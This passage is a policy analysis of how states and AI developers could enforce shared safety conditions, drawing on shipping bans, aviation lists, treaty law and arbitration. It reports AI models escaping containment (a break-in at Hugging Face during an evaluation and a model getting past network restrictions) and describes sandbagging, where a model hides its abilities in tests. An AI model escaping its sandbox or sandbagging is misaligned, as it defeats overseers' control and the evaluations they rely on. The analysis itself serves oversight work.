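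In June 2025, Nauru, the sponsoring state, and its contractor updated their sponsorship agreement. In a clause that the International Seabed Authority quotes, Nauru promises not to dispute or obstruct the group's American application, except to defend its own rights or reputation. Nauru had a treaty duty to supervise the company, yet it promised not to oppose the plan that prompted the inquiry. Tonga was negotiating a similar agreement. An AI treaty should prohibit such side agreements and require members to disclose any they already have.

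The Authority's members still have some leverage over the company. Under the Convention, more than 170 states must refuse to recognise rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside its rules. The Metals Company needs ships, processing plants and buyers, and it might need some of them in those states. PJ Media reports that the company is considering existing processing facilities overseas. Greenpeace (2026) points to Allseas, an offshore contractor that owns shares in the company and has an operational role in the American application. A permit from NOAA would be worth much less if members acted against partners like these, but members have not yet had to decide whether to do so.

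### A company's signature beside states

Several AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside governments, but a signature creates an enforceable duty only if the text and the applicable law give it that effect. Signing doesn't make a company a party to a treaty. In the Anglo-Iranian Oil case of 1952, the International Court of Justice held that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation, even though Britain had been involved in negotiating it, so Britain could not rely on it as a treaty.

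A contract would be enough to require a halt, provided that the agreement is drafted as one. The signatories must state in it that they intend to be legally bound and name the law that governs it. Under English or American law, each party must normally give something in return for what it receives, but their promises to one another can meet this requirement. The duty must also be definite enough for a judge to apply. "Developer A will not release a model that has failed test X until evaluator Y confirms the fix" meets that standard, but a promise to support evaluation where appropriate does not.

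The parties then need somewhere to enforce it. Arbitration, where the parties choose private judges and agree to accept their decision, suits a mixed group of states and companies because nobody has to trust another party's courts. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 states must enforce arbitral awards, with limited exceptions. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator should normally issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file, which would fit within the 30 days before Developer A's release. States that sign should waive their immunity from such proceedings if the developers are to have any claim against them.

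The remedy is harder to draft because ordinary damages compensate the other parties for their loss, and nine states would struggle to prove what they had lost on the day a dangerous model went on sale. The contract should therefore provide for an order that stops the release, with an agreed payment as a backup. The payment has to be large because Developer A earns $20 billion a year. A $1 billion bond would cost it about 18 days' revenue, which it might willingly pay to be first to market. An English court could refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the other parties' legitimate interest in performance, but their interest in avoiding a catastrophe would justify a large one.

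Each party to such a contract, including rival developers, could enforce it. However, no company has to sign, and one that does can leave when the contract allows, so the notice period matters a great deal. If Developer A had to give 12 months' notice and was still bound, announcing a release in 30 days would be a breach. Even then, the host state could pass a law that overrides the contract, or order the developer to supply the model to its armed forces. Arbitrators could award money to the other parties, but they could not make the host state enforce a halt.

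### Exclusion lists

States can put a developer on an exclusion list without its signature, because every state already controls entry to its own ports, airspace and markets. The agreement commits the members to use that control together. Shipping, aviation and fishing each have such lists.

| | Paris Memorandum port bans | EU Air Safety List | Regional fishing lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on the list | One ship | One airline, or every airline that a state certifies | One vessel |
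| Grounds | Repeated detentions, or defying one | Serious safety defects, or poor supervision by the home authority | Evidence of illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing |
| Who decides | The port state that detained the ship | The European Commission, after a committee of member states gives its opinion | The regional body's members, usually by consensus |
| What members do | Refuse entry to their ports | Keep the airline out of their airspace | Refuse port services, landings and registration |
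| How a listing ends | The banning state lifts it after a new inspection | The Commission accepts evidence of improvement | Members accept that the vessel has a new, unconnected owner or that its flag state has punished it |

#### Port bans

The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control is an arrangement among 28 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada, though its members suspended Russia in 2022. Their inspectors board foreign ships and detain those with serious defects until the owner repairs them. The members also place flag states, the countries where ships are registered, on a white, grey or black list based on their ships' record over three years.

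A ship on a black-listed flag gets a ban after three detentions in 36 months, and a ship on a grey-listed flag after three in 24 months. Any ship gets one if it sails in defiance of a detention or fails to turn up at the agreed repair yard. The Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* sets out what happens next:

1. A ban for repeated detentions takes effect as soon as the ship leaves port. The banning state notifies the owner, the flag state and all the other members, and the ship goes on a public list.
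2. A first ban for repeated detentions lasts at least three months, a second at least 12 and a third 24.
3. To end the ban, the owner submits documents from the flag state and the ship's classification society, a private body that certifies its construction, and pays for a new inspection.
4. After a third ban, the owner must also meet extra conditions, such as moving the ship to a white-listed flag. If it does not, or if inspectors detain the ship again later, the exclusion is permanent.

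One port state's decision to ban a ship closes the ports of every other member except the ship's own flag state, without a vote. The owner can appeal under the banning state's law. According to the Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (banning)*, the ban stays with the ship through a sale or a change of flag, so the owner cannot escape it by renaming the ship or selling it to an associate.

Bans are rare. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans in 2025, or one ban for about every 870 inspections. There were 15 bans in 2024 and 11 in 2023. Members rely mostly on inspection and detention, and keep bans for the few owners who ignore them. Members also pay attention to flags because detention rates vary widely between them. Over three years, inspectors detained ships registered in Cameroon 44 times in 138 inspections, and ships registered in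 Denmark 15 times in 1,163.

The current rule on repeated detentions does not apply to ships with white-listed flags. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)271* (2023) proposed extending the rule to them. An AI exclusion list should not include a similar exemption for developers from well-regarded states, since those states may host the most capable models.

#### Banned airlines and fishing vessels

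A 2005 regulation created the EU Air Safety List. Member states and the EU's aviation safety agency send evidence to the Commission, which must normally let the airline see the file and respond. A committee of member states gives its opinion before the Commission publishes a decision that applies across the Union. A member state that cannot wait can impose its own ban immediately. After the Commission's June 2025 update, the list contained 169 airlines. Of these, 142 were listed because aviation authorities in 17 states supervised them poorly, 22 were Russian, and only five were listed for their own safety failings.

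Regional bodies keep the fishing lists, and each body manages certain stocks or an area of ocean. A member submits evidence about a vessel, the secretariat circulates a draft list, and the flag state can reply. A compliance committee then reviews the case, and the full membership decides, usually at an annual meeting. Several bodies also adopt one another's listings. Decisions usually require consensus, so a member can block the listing of its own vessel. In 2020, New Zealand reported that the Russian vessel *Palmer* had been fishing in closed Antarctic waters, and Russia blocked the listing. In the invented case, the host state could likewise block a listing of Developer A.

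#### Whether the lists changed behaviour

The research supports a moderate claim for inspections and a weaker one for bans. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001 and found that the number of defects fell by 63% from one inspection to the next. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because inspectors choose ships that look bad and many of those will look better next time. The study also measures inspection and repair, so it provides little evidence about how a ban changes an owner's conduct.

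There is good evidence that some shipowners respond to enforcement by changing flags. Cariou and Wolff (2011) linked poor inspection results to later changes of flag or classification society. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (Österblom et al., 2010) tracked illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean from 1995 to 2009 and found that operators shifted to flags of states with progressively weaker governance. Illegal catches of toothfish, the main target, also fell a great deal over those years. Enforcement seems to have driven many vessels out of the business and pushed the most determined ones to flags of weaker states. It is hard to say how much the lists contributed, because patrols and trade document requirements were tightening at the same time.

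Some shipowners now avoid inspection. The Paris MoU reports that substandard ships may pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, so inspectors never board them. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) describes a growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates. Owners either give up trade with Paris members or use false papers to keep it, which suggests that the bans do hurt them. But the bans also leave the most dangerous ships outside the inspection system.

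For airlines, the best evidence comes from individual countries. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, began to readmit some in 2009 and lifted the last bans in 2018, as Indonesia improved its supervision. American regulators had also downgraded Indonesia in 2007, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the EU ban alone. An airline finds it harder than a shipowner to change country, because its licence, routes and staff are mostly tied to its home state. AI developers resemble airlines in this respect, at least for now.

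### How well the lists would fit AI developers

Because there are so few frontier developers, a list would be easy to write but hard to use. Paris inspectors examine thousands of ships a year, so they can base their rules on statistics and treat a ban as routine. When a port turns away one bulk carrier, another can carry the cargo. Banning a frontier developer would always be a political event, and the members' own hospitals, banks and ministries might depend on its models. Waiting for three detentions before imposing a ban would also be far too slow for a model that could cause a catastrophe on its first release.

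Unlike a ship, which must enter a port to earn money, a developer can deliver its service from a data centre on another continent. Members would have to target what the developer still needs inside their territory, such as business customers, payments and local hosting. Large companies would mostly obey a ban, because they have lawyers and assets that a court can reach. Individuals could often get round it with software that hides their location. In the invented case, the nine states other than the host state control access to 30% of Developer A's revenue. If customers accounting for a tenth of that revenue evaded the ban, the developer would still lose 27% of its revenue, or $5.4 billion a year. This would be a serious loss for the company, but a determined attacker could still get access to the model.

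The port ban follows a ship because every large ship has a permanent identification number, but a model has no such permanent identifier. Developer A could rename its model, retrain it slightly or license it to another company, and the model would no longer match its listing. The listing should therefore cover the developer, its affiliates, the model and anything derived from it, and put the burden on the developer to show that a new product is not a derivative. These measures don't help once a model's weights are public, so the members have to act before the developer publishes them.

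Developers are easier to reach through their suppliers than through their customers. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. A developer with no customers in the member states may still need chips or cloud services from them, so its suppliers should also have to respect the exclusion list.

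### Certifying the host state

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions instead of companies. The organization would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and check whether each jurisdiction's laws and regulators met them, leaving national authorities to supervise developers. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to them. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposal suggests a training threshold of 10^24 operations.

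Both trade rules could be conditions of certification. A state that kept buying AI products from an uncertified neighbour would then risk its own certificate, so it would have a reason to enforce the ban even when it would prefer not to. The scheme would therefore go beyond a promise of due diligence, because a host state that supervised badly would lose trade without anyone having to win a case against it. Developers would also have a reason to lobby their own government for proper regulation, since their exports would depend on it.

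The EU Air Safety List already works largely in this way, as most of the airlines on it are there because their national authorities oversee them inadequately. The approach may be harder to apply to AI. In June 2025 the EU added airlines from Suriname and Tanzania, which European passengers could manage without, but refusing certification to the United States or China would cut members off from many of the most capable models. Members would therefore be tempted to certify an inadequate regulator, which would make every later certificate less credible.

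The trade rule would also be hard to apply to AI. A customs officer can find out where a car was assembled, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Services that cross borders over the internet do not pass through customs. Members would probably have to rely on importers' declarations, backed by audits and penalties for false ones.

Certification is too slow and too broad for the hypothetical case. A country's certificate might remain valid for years, while a developer could break its commitments within a month. If the host state lost its certificate because of Developer A, every other developer based there would lose its markets too, even if it had met every safety condition. The nine states could more reasonably put Developer A alone on an exclusion list, and threaten the certificate only if the host state kept sheltering developers that broke their commitments.

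## Defining when a developer has abandoned its safety conditions

A host state's order, an arbitration claim and a place on an exclusion list all need a defined trigger. A breach can be hard to recognise because a developer can stop meeting its safety conditions by accident, in secret, in public, by rewriting its own rules or by leaving the agreement. A trigger that treats all of these alike will penalise some companies for disclosing their failures and let others avoid enforcement by changing their rules or withdrawing.

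### Material breach as a starting point

Treaty law already separates serious breaches from trivial ones. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". The test is how much the provision matters, so even a brief violation can qualify if the provision is essential.

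An AI agreement can use this test by naming its essential provisions. In the invented case, the ban on releasing a model that has failed its test would be essential, and a filing deadline would not. In a review of its own compliance in 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. A delay like that should not lead ten governments to open an enforcement procedure.

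Article 60 applies to states, so drafters have to write an equivalent for developers, and they should improve on how treaty law handles announcements. The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case of 1997 concerned a treaty on Danube dams. Czechoslovakia had begun building works that would let it divert the river unilaterally, and Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water that October. By the same reasoning, Developer A might not be in breach while it prepares its release.

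Under English contract law, if one party announces that it will not perform an essential obligation, the other party may act immediately, before performance is due. The agreement can adopt this rule by making a developer's announcement of a prohibited release enough to trigger enforcement.

Drafters should not copy the consequences in Article 60, which mostly allow the other parties to suspend or end the treaty. If one party's breach radically changes everyone's position, any other party can suspend its own performance. In an AI agreement, this could allow developers to drop their tests once a rival had dropped its own. A treaty's own rules on breach override Article 60, so the agreement can provide that one developer's breach does not release the others. Some developers will be less willing to join such an agreement, because they would have to keep their promises while a rival ignored its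 own, at least until the response to the breach took effect.

### Which events should open the procedure

| Event | Example | Does it open the enforcement procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident despite compliance | A model that passed every required test causes harm | No, but it opens an inquiry |
| Hidden breach | The developer conceals a failed test and releases the model | Yes, on credible evidence |
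| Open breach | The developer releases a failed model, or announces that it will | Yes, immediately |
| Revision of the developer's own rules | The developer makes a required test optional | Yes, if the new rule is weaker than the agreed condition |
| Withdrawal from the agreement | The developer gives notice that it is leaving | No, but its duties continue during the notice period |

Opening the procedure after any serious accident would meet the public's expectation of a response to visible harm, but it would discourage reporting, because a company that reported an accident would face enforcement even if it had kept its promises. Civil aviation deals with this problem by separating investigation from blame. Under the international rules, accident investigators aim only to prevent further accidents and leave blame to other proceedings. An inquiry into an AI accident could conclude that the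 safety condition was too weak, in which case the parties should amend it, or that the developer had broken it.

A hidden breach is worse than an open one because the other parties cannot protect themselves from a breach they do not know about. It is difficult to choose how much evidence to require before the procedure starts. Rivals can use it to harass one another if a rumour is enough, but it will never start if proof is required. A signed statement from an employee or an unexplained gap in test records seems a sensible minimum.

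Evidence of a violation has to reach people outside the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promptly notifies its board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but public notice is optional. A collective agreement should require developers to send such reports to the other parties, or to a body that acts for them.

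An open breach is the easiest case. The developer may have a defence, such as a faulty test or an order from its host state, but it can raise that defence after the procedure begins.

Withdrawal is harder to classify, because a developer can leave the day before a release if withdrawing has no consequences, but few companies will join if it counts as an offence. The best compromise is to require a long notice period, as in a contract, and to have a developer's duties continue after it leaves for any model that failed a test while it was a member.

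The notice rule needs exact wording. In 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that it would be out the next day. An AI agreement should require the full notice period each time a party announces that it is leaving.

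### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

A carelessly worded trigger is most likely to miss a developer's revision of its own rules. Anthropic's policy provides a real example. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

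Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated the company's plans for itself, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason, which Askell and colleagues had also given in 2019, was that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

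A duty to delay survives in an appendix. It covers "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. It applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
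- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

Neither duty applies in the situation that worries most people, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

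Anthropic's rewrite of its policy broke no rule, since the policy allowed amendments with the board's approval and Anthropic published both the new text and its reasons. A trigger that compared the company's conduct with its current policy would therefore not have been activated, even though the company had removed an unconditional promise to stop. The agreed condition has to be in the collective agreement itself, where a company cannot amend it alone.

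Anthropic's reasoning also supports such an agreement. If the company gave up its promise because nobody else was bound by a similar one, it might accept a condition that also bound its competitors. This is only a hopeful inference, because Anthropic has not had to make that choice.

The enforcement procedure should not open for every revision, because some revisions strengthen oversight. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further updates between April and July. One of them, version 3.2, gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, the power to approve external reviewers.

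The effect of other changes is harder to judge. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider threat from its security standard, and described the change as minor. After missing the three-month deadline for evaluations in 2024, it extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. That may have been right, but a company that can extend deadlines it has missed will rarely be in breach for long.

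The parties to a collective agreement need to see revisions to a developer's safety policy before they take effect. Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect. A collective agreement could require 60 days' notice, a marked-up copy and a statement of whether each change weakens an agreed condition. The parties would then not need to meet about most revisions.

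### OpenAI's permission to adjust

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) poses a different problem because it allows OpenAI to relax its own rules. If another developer releases a system at either of the framework's two risk levels, High or Critical capability, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

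The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement, and the posts from 7 October to 9 November listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no replacement.

The conditions are better than nothing, especially the public acknowledgement, which would give the other parties a dated document. But they set no minimum level of safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI required 8. If a rival released a similar model with a score of 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective, provided it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. Any other developer with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful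 company would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

In a collective agreement, Developer A's breach should cause the other developers to act against Developer A. A clause like OpenAI's would also permit them to relax their own safeguards, which is the opposite of what enforcement is for. The agreement should therefore override such clauses, or at least require the other parties' consent before a developer uses one.

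A developer may also be unable to satisfy the first condition honestly. OpenAI acknowledges in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it cannot tell whether other labs keep comparable standards. If so, it can hardly confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are worse. Shared inspection would help OpenAI as much as it would governments.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

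OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026, and the incident is hard to classify as one of the five events. OpenAI had not announced that it was dropping a condition. Its framework required safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, before "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cyber capability. The framework does not specify whether an evaluation counts as internal deployment. If it does, the break-in may be evidence of a breach. Otherwise, OpenAI had an accident while complying with a rule that was too narrow.

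OpenAI has since said that isolating test environments is not enough to contain highly capable models, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The report also describes another incident on 20 September, when a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. One escape justifies an inquiry, but a similar incident about two months later gives the other parties reason to ask whether the developer is meeting its conditions at all. The Paris Memorandum similarly bans ships after repeated detentions.

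Taken together, the cases suggest a definition along these lines. A developer abandons a safety condition if it:

1. releases or uses a model in a way that the condition forbids, or announces that it will
2. conceals a test result or an incident that it had to report
3. brings into force a rule of its own that is weaker than the condition
4. denies an evaluator the access needed to check compliance, and does not restore it within ten days
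5. has a second serious incident of the same kind within 12 months, unless it can show that it met the condition both times

The fourth item may be the most important. Without it, a developer can defend itself by making sure that nobody has any evidence.

### Choosing a threshold

The definition assumes that the parties know which models the condition covers and what the developer must do about them. The parties can base the threshold on computing power, capability tests, missing safeguards or incidents.

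| Basis | How a developer can evade it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Split the training among many small sites, or under-report it | Better methods reach the same capability with less computation |
| Capability tests | Test a weakened version, or use a model that underperforms when tested | Models outgrow the tests, and new tools bring out abilities the tests missed |
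| Missing safeguards | Install safeguards that exist on paper but are easy to defeat | Attackers learn to get round them |
| Incidents | Fail to report, or describe the incident as minor | New kinds of harm fall outside the definition |

Computing power is the only one of the four that a party can measure before a model exists, so it is the natural basis for a limit on training. But a fixed limit becomes looser as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a developer could use 10^25 operations to build a model that would have needed 8 × 10^25 at the start, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would cover only much more capable models than intended.

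Capability tests come closer to measuring the actual danger, but passing one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. A developer and an evaluator could also disagree in good faith about the same results. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

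OpenAI's November proposal bases thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would have developers show their safeguards before reaching each threshold. Perplexity is easier to calculate than the danger of a cyberattack, but the parties would have to agree on which text to measure it on. Later training or better tools can also make a model more useful to an attacker without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

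Crossing a capability threshold is not misconduct in itself. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November after rating it Critical, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. Such a release is wrong only if the safeguards are inadequate. A capability test should determine which models need safeguards, and missing safeguards should trigger enforcement. Computing power can be a simple way to decide which models to test.

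The safeguards have to be specific enough to check, which is harder to ensure than it used to be. Anthropic's earlier policies listed the controls required at each level of capability. Version 3.0 mostly replaced these lists for future models with a requirement to argue strongly that the risk is contained, because the company had found lists too rigid. A good argument is probably a better guide to safety than an outdated list, but an inspector can check a list quickly. The agreement could keep a short list of minimum controls for the trigger and have the evaluator assess the fuller argument.

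Incidents should be a backstop for triggering the procedure, and the level of harm required matters. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a reasonable definition of what the company wants to prevent, but as a trigger it would start the procedure only after a catastrophe, and it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

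### What inspectors can check now

The main survey of the subject, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), concludes that governments could probably verify many agreements soon if they had substantial political will and the monitored countries took part. The vast majority of the methods surveyed still need years of research, but access can make up for some of the missing technology.

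Inspectors could start physical checks immediately by visiting data centres, counting the AI chips and installing cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Interviews and whistleblower programmes have a long record in other fields and can cover almost any claim, including whether a company hid a failed test.

Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. An inspector could re-run part of a developer's declared work and compare the results, but this needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Another method limits the flow of data in and out of a group of chips, so they can answer users' questions but cannot join a large training run elsewhere. The survey describes this method as promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology. Tamper-resistant devices that monitor chips could take less than two years to design and test. None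 of these methods would reliably catch a determined government that hid its training across many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

A developer could also release a different model from the one evaluators tested. Secure hardware could show that the two are the same, though current chips may not resist an attack by a well-resourced state.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion two years later. It divides verification methods into those that rely on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and that identifying ones both countries would accept needs more research and testing.

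These studies address a harder problem than the invented case. Scher and Thiergart imagine states that hide their training from one another. Developer A is a company that wants to sell a product, so anyone with an account can discover that it has released the model. The parties would mainly need to confirm that the test result was genuine and that the safeguards worked. On-site evaluators can help with both. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, that the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI arranged these assessments itself, so a collective agreement would have to give evaluators a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's invitation.

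Violations involving a developer's internal use of a model remain the hardest to detect, because the evidence is in the company's own records and the people best able to notice them are its employees.

### How many alarms would be false

When breaches are rare, a large share of a fairly accurate check's alarms can be false. Suppose the agreement covers 20 new models a year, two of which are in breach, and a check catches 90% of breaches but wrongly flags 5% of the other models. On average, it will catch 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 breaches a year and raise 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 false alarms, so one in three alarms will be false.

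That is tolerable if an alarm only opens an inquiry, but it would be worrying if each alarm took a company's product off the market in ten countries. A second check with the same accuracy changes the numbers a great deal, depending on how the parties combine the results.

| Rule | Breaches caught per year | Breaches missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 33% |
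| Two checks, and both must flag the model | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.045 | 3% |
| Two checks, and either can flag the model | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.76 | 47% |

If both checks must agree, a false alarm happens about once in 22 years, but the parties miss almost twice as many breaches. They can keep most of the benefit by opening the procedure when one check flags a model and using the second to decide whether to make a finding. If the second check clears the model, the evaluators should investigate why the results differ before anyone closes the case.

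This assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that whatever the model's true status, an error in one check does not make an error in the other more likely. Two evaluators who run the same test questions on the same copy of the model are far from independent. If the second evaluator repeated half of the first one's false alarms, instead of 5% of them, there would be 0.45 false alarms a year, and more than one in five confirmed alarms would be false. A model that recognised tests and hid its abilities could fool both evaluators, and the second check would then catch nothing that the first had missed. The agreement should require the second evaluator to use different tests and different staff, and preferably a different kind of evidence, such as usage records or interviews.

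The share of alarms that are false would also rise if the agreement worked. If deterrence cut breaches from two a year to one, a single check would catch 0.9 breaches a year and raise 0.95 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Developers would then complain, with some justification, that most accusations were unfounded, even though the check was as accurate as before.

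## Deciding that a breach has occurred and when a halt ends

A check that flags a model only starts the enforcement procedure. Somebody then has to decide whether the developer is in breach, and Developer A plans to release its model in 30 days. International bodies have usually taken much longer than that to judge breaches, partly because the facts are hard to establish and partly because the accused often has allies who vote on the decision.

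### A procedure that fits into 30 days

| Step | Who could do it | Main risk of delay or capture | Deadline in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | An evaluator, an employee, a member state or the developer | An evaluator that the developer pays keeps quiet | Day 0, when Developer A announces the release |
| Interim measures | A standing panel of three experts | A rival uses them to hold up a competitor | Day 2 |
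| Technical review | Safety institutes from two states | The developer withholds access, or an institute protects its own country's company | Day 12 |
| Developer's reply | Developer A | Requests for more time use up the month | Day 16 |
| Finding | A council of the ten states | The host state and its allies block the vote | Day 18 |
| Appeal | A court or arbitrators | The halt stops while the appeal runs | 60 days after the finding, with the halt in force |
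| Lifting | An evaluator, subject to objection by the council | States keep the halt going for commercial reasons, or end it as a favour | 14 days after the evaluator confirms the fix |

If the host state must order a halt within five days of a finding, the order comes on day 23, with a week to spare.

Reports should go to a secretariat that must send them to every party within a day, because an official who is allowed to hold a report back will come under pressure to do so. States can act quickly once they have a report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, sent its members a critical report on Iran on 31 May 2025, according to MyJoyOnline, and its board found Iran in non-compliance 12 days later, although the failures went back to 2019.

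The technical review should settle the facts before governments vote on them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works this way. In 2018 its member states told its staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and in April 2020 the investigators reported on three attacks from March 2017. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) records that they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible. That standard would also suit an AI halt, because the parties can reverse a halt and proof beyond reasonable doubt would take too long.

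Syria gave the investigators no access, and they reached a conclusion without it. Reviewers of an AI model should also be free to reach a conclusion if they are denied access. The host state's safety institute may know the model best, but the host government pays the institute's staff. The institute could supply evidence while institutes from two other states write the review.

Four days is a short time for a developer to reply. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to comply, but Syria had to declare weapons and production sites. Developer A only has to postpone a release. The deadline is fair if the developer sees the evidence at the start of the review and can bring new evidence on appeal.

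### Interim measures

Courts can order a party to hold off while they decide a case. The International Court of Justice does so if the claim is plausible, the matter is urgent and the harm could be irreparable. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The court made the order the next day, and Arizona executed him that evening. In 2001 the court ruled that such orders are legally binding. The case still shows that a fast order achieves little unless somebody has a duty to carry it out immediately. An AI agreement should place that duty on every member, including the host state.

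Whether the harm from a release is irreparable depends largely on whether the developer could still switch the model off, which it can't do once the weights are public. The panel should therefore order a hold almost automatically if a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that failed a test, and ask for stronger evidence in other cases.

A 21-day hold imposed on day 2 would last until day 23, when the host state's order is due. It would not delay Developer A's release, which is planned for a week later, but it would prevent the company from bringing the date forward.

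Holds on models already in use are more expensive, and even good checks raise false alarms. English courts usually make a claimant promise to compensate the defendant if an interim order proves unjustified. The ten states could jointly make a similar promise, so that no state risks paying all the compensation itself for reporting a suspected breach. For a model that earns $3 billion a year, a mistaken 21-day hold would cost about $173 million in lost revenue, or about $17 million for each state.

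### The record of five decision rules

#### Hungary and unanimity without the accused

Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU can suspend the voting rights of a member state that seriously and persistently breaches the Union's values. All the other member states must first agree that the breach exists. For a formal warning, only 80% of them must agree (Euronews, 2025).

The European Parliament opened the Article 7 procedure against Hungary in September 2018 over concerns that included the courts, corruption and press freedom. European Movement Ireland (2025) counted eight hearings by May 2025. XpatLoop's *EC Still Shares Concerns that Triggered Article 7 Procedure Against Hungary* (2025) reports nine by that November and no progress on most of the European Commission's concerns. The member states had not even adopted recommendations, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's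 *Questions and recommendations for Hungary in the Article 7 procedure*.

Taking away the accused state's vote does not help if another state will veto sanctions against it. The Commission had opened the same procedure against Poland in 2017, so for six years the EU had two accused governments, and Hungary's government had promised to veto any sanctions on Poland. Neither case reached the sanctions stage (Genovese, 2026, *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*). The EU closed the Polish case in 2024, after a change of government.

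While the procedure under Article 7 remained at the stage of hearings, the EU blocked about €18 billion in funding for Hungary, of which Hungary had permanently lost €1 billion by November 2025. It used other rules, including a budget regulation that needs only a qualified majority of governments. tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports that Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian opponent of the former prime minister Viktor Orbán, argues that he lost power in 2026 because the money had stopped. She has an interest in that argument, and elections have many causes.

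#### Syria and the two-thirds vote

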